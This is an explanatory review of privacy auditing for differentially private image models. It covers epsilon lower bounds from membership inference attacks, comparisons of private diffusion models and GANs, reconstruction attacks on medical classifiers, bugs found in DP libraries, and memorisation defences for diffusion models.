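A differential privacy guarantee limits how well any attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody could carry out. Researchers measure how much a private model leaks in practice by attacking it and counting how often they succeed. Few have done this with private diffusion models, so some of the best evidence comes from classifiers trained with DP-SGD.

### How an attack gives a lower bound on ε

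A privacy audit uses an attack's success rate to find a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The auditor trains a model many times, half the time with Anna's scan and half without it, then uses the attack to guess which runs included the scan. If the guesses are right more often than a given $\varepsilon$ allows, the true $\varepsilon$ must be larger.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the usual calculation. Let $\alpha$ be the attack's false positive rate and $\beta$ its false negative rate, which is the share of runs with Anna's scan that the attack misses. Then

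$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha-\delta}{\bar\beta},\ \ln\frac{1-\bar\beta-\delta}{\bar\alpha},\ 0\right\}$$

The bars mark the upper end of a confidence interval, because the auditor estimates the error rates from a limited number of runs. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 20%, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.1$, ignoring $\delta$ and the confidence interval.

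Proving a large $\varepsilon$ this way takes a very large number of runs. If an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the scan and 1,000 without it, its true error rates could still be about 0.3%, so the audit would prove only that $\varepsilon \ge 5.8$. Proving $\varepsilon \ge 10$ would take about 66,000 runs of each kind without a mistake.

An auditor can do much better by using the fact that the privacy noise is Gaussian. The two error rates then give a lower bound on $\mu$, the parameter of the trade-off curve:

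$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-\bar\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar\beta)$$

In the same example, with the same error rates, $\mu$ is at least 2.12, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 10.7 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The general formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of 2.1 because it makes no assumption about the rare outcomes that determine $\varepsilon$. The Gaussian formula works those out from the common outcomes, so it is valid only if the training procedure follows the Gaussian curve.

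An audit can prove that a stated $\varepsilon$ is too low, but not that a model is safe, because a low result may mean either that the model leaks little or that the attack was poor.

### An attack on private digit generators

In September 2025, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues published *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, which they describe as the first systematic test of membership inference on private image generators. They split MNIST into two halves, trained the target model on part of one half, and kept the rest of that half as images the model had not seen. They used the other half to train 20 shadow models, copies that an attacker trains in the same way as the target to learn how a model treats images it has and hasn't seen.

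The diffusion model was a small version of DPDM with 32 noisy copies per image. The attack measured the model's denoising loss on an image and checked whether that loss was more typical of images inside or outside the training set. For the GANs, the attack used the discriminator's raw output, which scores how real an image looks. One GAN updated its discriminator a fixed number of times for each generator update, and the other adjusted this number according to how well the discriminator was detecting generated images.

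The table shows the attacker's advantage, followed by the limits from the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair and from the Gaussian trade-off curve at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| ε | Diffusion model | Adaptive GAN | Fixed GAN | Limit from the pair | Limit from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.57 | n/a | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.425 |
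| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.462 | 0.107 |

Even at $\varepsilon = 10$, private training removed most of the diffusion model's measured leakage. Tightening the guarantee from $\varepsilon = 10$ to $\varepsilon = 1$ made much less difference. If 1% of the pictures an attacker checked were training images, a picture that this attack flagged as a training image would have a 2.6% chance of being one without DP and a 1.4% chance at $\varepsilon = 10$.

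These results also show that a weak audit proves little. Putting the diffusion model's error rates into the general formula, and ignoring sampling error, gives $\varepsilon \ge 0.34$ for the run at $\varepsilon = 10$. The same formula gives only $\varepsilon \ge 2.1$ for the model trained without privacy noise, which has no useful guarantee.

The attack's advantage of 0.10 at $\varepsilon = 1$ looks too high. It is almost the most that the curve allows, and an attack on ordinary digits shouldn't get that close to a worst-case limit. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.52 at $\varepsilon = 1$, where guessing gives 0.50. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training set. If the attack's scores were roughly Gaussian, this AUC would correspond to an advantage of about 0.03. The paper gives no margins of error for the attacks,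 and the limits from the curve are also approximate because it doesn't state the noise multipliers.

| ε | Diffusion FID | Adaptive GAN FID | Fixed GAN FID | Diffusion AUC | Adaptive GAN AUC | Fixed GAN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 3.1 | n/a | 5.1 | 0.75 | n/a | 0.74 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 18.6 | 39.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 30.2 | 34.1 | 101.8 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 183.2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

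The diffusion model was much worse than the original DPDM, which had FIDs of 5.01 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 23.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Sebag and colleagues cut the network's base width to a quarter to train it on one GPU, and used batches of 128 instead of 4,096. A better generator with the same $\varepsilon$ might leak a different amount.

### Do private diffusion models leak more than private GANs?

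The paper concludes that they do, and supports this with a proof and the experiment. The proof can't settle the question, because it only compares upper limits on leakage.

The paper's reason for the diffusion model's higher limit is also doubtful. The paper argues that the large weights in the training loss make the model more sensitive to each training image. With the usual settings, these weights range from about 4 at the heaviest noise level to about 250,000 at the lightest. But the attack uses the unweighted denoising error, and clipping limits how far one image can move the network at each step, whatever the weights are. The weights appear in the limit only because the proof bounds the change in the weighted loss and then converts it to the unweighted error; a direct proof would bound the unweighted error without using the weights.

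The proof also assumes that removing Anna's scan changes only the steps whose batches would have contained it. This is false after the first such step, because the networks trained with and without the scan then have different weights, which changes the gradients of all the other images.

The experiment is better evidence. The adaptive GAN had almost the same FID as the diffusion model at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5$, so it didn't resist the attack merely because it had learned less about the digits. Without privacy noise, attacking the discriminator worked nearly as well as attacking the diffusion model, so the discriminator attack wasn't useless. One plausible explanation for the GAN's resistance is that a private GAN's generator never sees a real image.

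The experiment covers only one dataset of simple digits, although the paper's abstract refers to results "across datasets". It also compares attacks that need different kinds of access. Sebag and colleagues call both attacks "black-box" because they don't use the model's parameters or gradients. But an attack on the diffusion model needs the denoiser's loss on chosen images, which anyone can calculate from published weights but not from generated images alone. An attack on the GAN needs the discriminator, which a developer can delete and still publish the generator. Neither attack would be possible if a hospital released only artificial scans.

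It's a reasonable hypothesis that GANs leak less than diffusion models on simple images, but that doesn't justify accepting a larger $\varepsilon$ for a GAN, because the worst-case limit at a given $\varepsilon$ is the same for both.

### Why the measured leakage is below the limit

Calculating the limit from the curve instead of the pair removes over a third of the gap at $\varepsilon = 10$ without any change to the model. Older privacy accountants also give somewhat looser bounds, and the digit experiment used the one that Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016.

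Most of the rest comes from which images and attackers the tests involve. The guarantee has to hold for the most exposed image possible, while the experiment averages over thousands of ordinary digits. If a model completely exposed 1% of its training images and revealed nothing about the others, the average advantage would be 0.01, the same as for the private GANs. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$ rules out complete exposure, but with an average of 0.01, about one image in 68 could still leak as much as the curve allows.

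The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Its shadow models never trained on the target's own images, so the attacker couldn't learn how the loss on a particular image changes when that image is in the training set. The strongest attack on non-private CIFAR-10 models used this information.

Auditors can close nearly all of the gap between measured leakage and the guaranteed limit by changing both the planted record and what the attacker sees. In the strongest audit by Nasr and colleagues, the auditor plants a gradient instead of an image, gives it length $C$, the maximum that clipping allows, and checks every noisy update for it. An ordinary image pushes the weights less consistently, because its gradient changes direction as the model learns and may be shorter than $C$.

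The estimates from this audit nearly matched the proven $\varepsilon$, even when the rest of the training data were ordinary images. An audit from 2021 had also reached the bound, but only with a training set that was empty or held a single record, and it needed thousands of training runs. The newer audit needs only two, because each run has thousands of steps and the auditor can learn from each one. The accounting for DP-SGD is therefore nearly exact for the attacker it assumes, and a better proof couldn't lower $\varepsilon$ much without assuming a weaker attacker.

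Hiding the intermediate steps of training doesn't necessarily reduce leakage. In tests on classifiers, Pradhan and colleagues put the whole planted gradient into the parameter that moved least during ordinary training, because other images would disturb it least there. They looked only at how far that parameter had moved by the end of training, and still measured leakage close to the limit.

Planting an altered image instead of a gradient gave weaker results, especially late in training. It worked better on fine-tuned models than on a network trained from scratch. That could matter for private diffusion models because many of the best ones start from a public model, but none of these studies audited a private diffusion model. Pradhan and colleagues also warn that training too few models for an audit can understate leakage. When each batch had only a small chance of including the planted record,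 their estimate was still rising after 2,500 trained models.

### Is a large ε good enough in practice?

The gap may mean that developers can safely use a much larger $\varepsilon$ than theory recommends. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* for classifiers and for networks that outline organs. They compare three attackers who try to rebuild a training image. The worst-case attacker already has the image and only has to match it to the model. The relaxed attacker doesn't know the image in advance but has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails. The realistic attacker has the network and its training settings but no access to the data, and uses one of the strongest existing attacks.

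The table gives the theoretical limits for the first two attackers and the measured success of the third. For HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, the score is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. The liver score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

| Dataset | ε | Score | Worst-case attacker | Relaxed attacker | Realistic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
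| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.78% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | No DP | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver scans | 1 | 42.8% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| Liver scans | 20 | 79.1% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| Liver scans | 1 billion | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver scans | No DP | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

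Training with an $\varepsilon$ of one billion stopped the realistic attack completely and barely reduced accuracy, even though an $\varepsilon$ that large guarantees nothing. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent.

The length of the noise probably explains this result. For the skin photographs, the noise multiplier at $\varepsilon = 10^9$ was 0.02. In a network with a million parameters, the noise then has a total length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 20$ times the clipping norm. An attacker who has to rebuild an unknown picture from a gradient faces all of that noise. An attacker who already has the picture can calculate its gradient and look only in that direction, where the noise is 0.02 times the clipping norm. The same training run can therefore be very safe against the first attacker but highly vulnerable to the second.

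The recommendation makes sense for a hospital that would otherwise use no privacy noise and mainly worries that strangers might recover scans. But Ziller and colleagues don't claim that a large $\varepsilon$ prevents membership inference, and they say that stricter values are still necessary where that matters. They also didn't test image generators. A generator may output a copy of a training scan, so an attacker doesn't need to rebuild one from gradients. Very small amounts of noise might not prevent this copying.

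The other reading is that the attacks will improve. *DIME* (2026) points out that researchers chose the scores in existing attacks on diffusion models, such as the loss, by intuition and trial and error. Nobody had derived the best possible score from the way these models train. Its analysis includes a term for how many similar training images surround the candidate image, which earlier attacks on diffusion models ignored.

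Stronger audits of DP-SGD have measured leakage close to the limit given by its privacy analysis, which some researchers had thought greatly exaggerated real leakage. Leakage had also seemed to some to depend heavily on the dataset, a pattern that Nasr and colleagues attribute mostly to weak attacks. A hospital can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so the model has to withstand future attacks as well as current ones.

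Both readings can be partly right. Rebuilding an unknown scan from a network's gradients seems hard for reasons that better attacks won't remove. There is much less reason for confidence about membership inference at $\varepsilon = 10$, where the curve allows an advantage four times the largest measured, and the measurements come from one small study.

### Auditing a model without retraining it

The audits described so far need control over training, which outsiders don't have. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a finished model using only some images known to be in its training set and some known not to be. This method could suit a model like Stable Diffusion, because much of its training data came from public lists of web images.

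The known training images may differ from the images outside the training set for reasons unrelated to the model. If the training images are photographs from before 2020 and the others are from after 2023, an attack could tell them apart by the phones and cars in them, even if the model had leaked nothing. An ordinary audit avoids this problem because the auditor decides at random which images go into the training set.

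The researchers first estimate from each image's appearance alone how likely it is to be a training image, then correct for this in one of two ways. The first treats the difference in appearance between training images and other images as a separate leak and removes it from the total. If both leaks were Gaussian, with a total $\mu$ of 1.5 and a $\mu$ of 1.2 from appearance, the model's share would be $\sqrt{1.5^2 - 1.2^2} = 0.9$. The second, which usually gives a sharper result, adjusts each guess separately. If an image's appearance already makes it 90% likely to be a training image, a correct guess is only weak evidence that the model leaks.

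The method gave useful lower bounds for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a small language model. It works poorly if the two groups hardly overlap, and the researchers haven't tried it on a diffusion model. It also depends on good estimates of appearance, which are harder to check than a random draw.

### Bugs in privacy software

A privacy proof applies to a program only if the code correctly implements the algorithm that was analyzed. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source DP libraries in February 2026 and found 13 violations of the stated guarantees. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

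Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, and makes every noisy calculation in the second run return the same answer as in the first. Anna's record can then affect the rest of the program only by a route that bypasses the noise, so any remaining difference is a leak. The tool also checks whether the record changed the input to each noisy calculation by more than the program had allowed for. The method takes far less computing than a statistical audit and shows which noisy calculation went wrong, but the developer still has to find the cause in the code.

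Most of the bugs were in tools for tabular data. One library calculated its noise from the lower limit of each column and ignored the upper limit, and another could set the noise to zero under certain settings. The most important finding for diffusion models is about Opacus, which Dockhorn and colleagues and Sebag and colleagues both used. Opacus divides the gradients by an expected batch size that it calculates from the exact number of private images, but that number is itself private under the add-or-remove definition.

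The leak shrinks as the dataset grows, so it should hardly affect a model trained on tens of thousands of digit images. It matters more for a hospital with a few hundred scans, which could avoid it by setting the number by hand without using the exact count. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and it was still there. The tool found no violations in the DP-SGD code of two other libraries, JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, but Cebere and colleagues stress that a clean result doesn't prove a program correct.

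### Defences without a guarantee

Some researchers try to prevent copying directly instead of limiting every kind of leak. *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports that memorised images have unusually low loss during training. Its method, IET-AGC, skips an image whenever its loss falls below a set fraction of the recent average. It also splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and regularly averages the models' weights.

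The researchers generated 65,536 pictures from each CIFAR-10 model and counted those that were much closer to one training image than to its neighbours. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later version, IET-AGC+, which moves images that are often skipped to a different part of the data. Ambient Diffusion, an earlier method, trains on heavily corrupted images.

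| Training method | Memorised pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 111 | 8.81 |
| "DP-SGD" | 148 | 12.55 |
| Ambient Diffusion | 22 | 11.7 |
| IET-AGC | 14 | 8.34 |
| IET-AGC+ | 10 | 8.33 |

The method in the DP-SGD row isn't differentially private, so the row doesn't show that DP-SGD makes copying or image quality worse. Training with normal DP-SGD had failed in earlier work, so Liu, Guan and colleagues made the noise proportional to the length of the gradient, multiplied by a factor between 0.0002 and 0.0008. Because this noise depends on the private data, it gives no valid privacy guarantee, and there was also far too little of it. With batches of 128, these factors correspond to a normal noise multiplier of about 0.1 at most, compared with 2.5 or more in DPDM's MNIST runs. The count was also erratic, at 148, 101 and 124 for the three noise levels. The later paper repeats the figure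 of 148.

When a diffusion model is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers every image it generates, because generating images is post-processing and the guarantee still holds after post-processing. Both papers wrongly say that work on private diffusion models protects the training process but not the generated images.

For a model with a real guarantee, the definition of differential privacy limits how many training pictures it is likely to copy. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, if the model would practically never produce a given training picture without having seen it, the chance that a copy appears anywhere in the 65,536 generated pictures is at most about one in 100,000. Across all 50,000 training images, the expected number of such pictures copied is at most about 0.5. This limit does not cover pictures with near-duplicates in the dataset, since the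 model could learn them from the other copies.

IET-AGC reduces copying without worsening FID, which DP-SGD can't do when training from scratch. Some copying remains, however. On a set of about 5,000 dog photographs, the number of memorised pictures fell from 12,344 to 1,811, and to 1,083 with the later version. Neither paper tested membership inference, and a training image can detectably affect the loss even if the model never reproduces it.

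Dombrowski and Kainz argue that detecting memorisation is currently more practical than preventing it with DP, because detection works on existing models and doesn't reduce image quality. Because failing to find copies doesn't show that a model has none, they also estimate how much diffusion noise can be added to a training image before the model stops denoising it back to that exact image. This estimate can help a developer compare models or find risky prompts, but it sets no limit on what a different attack could recover.
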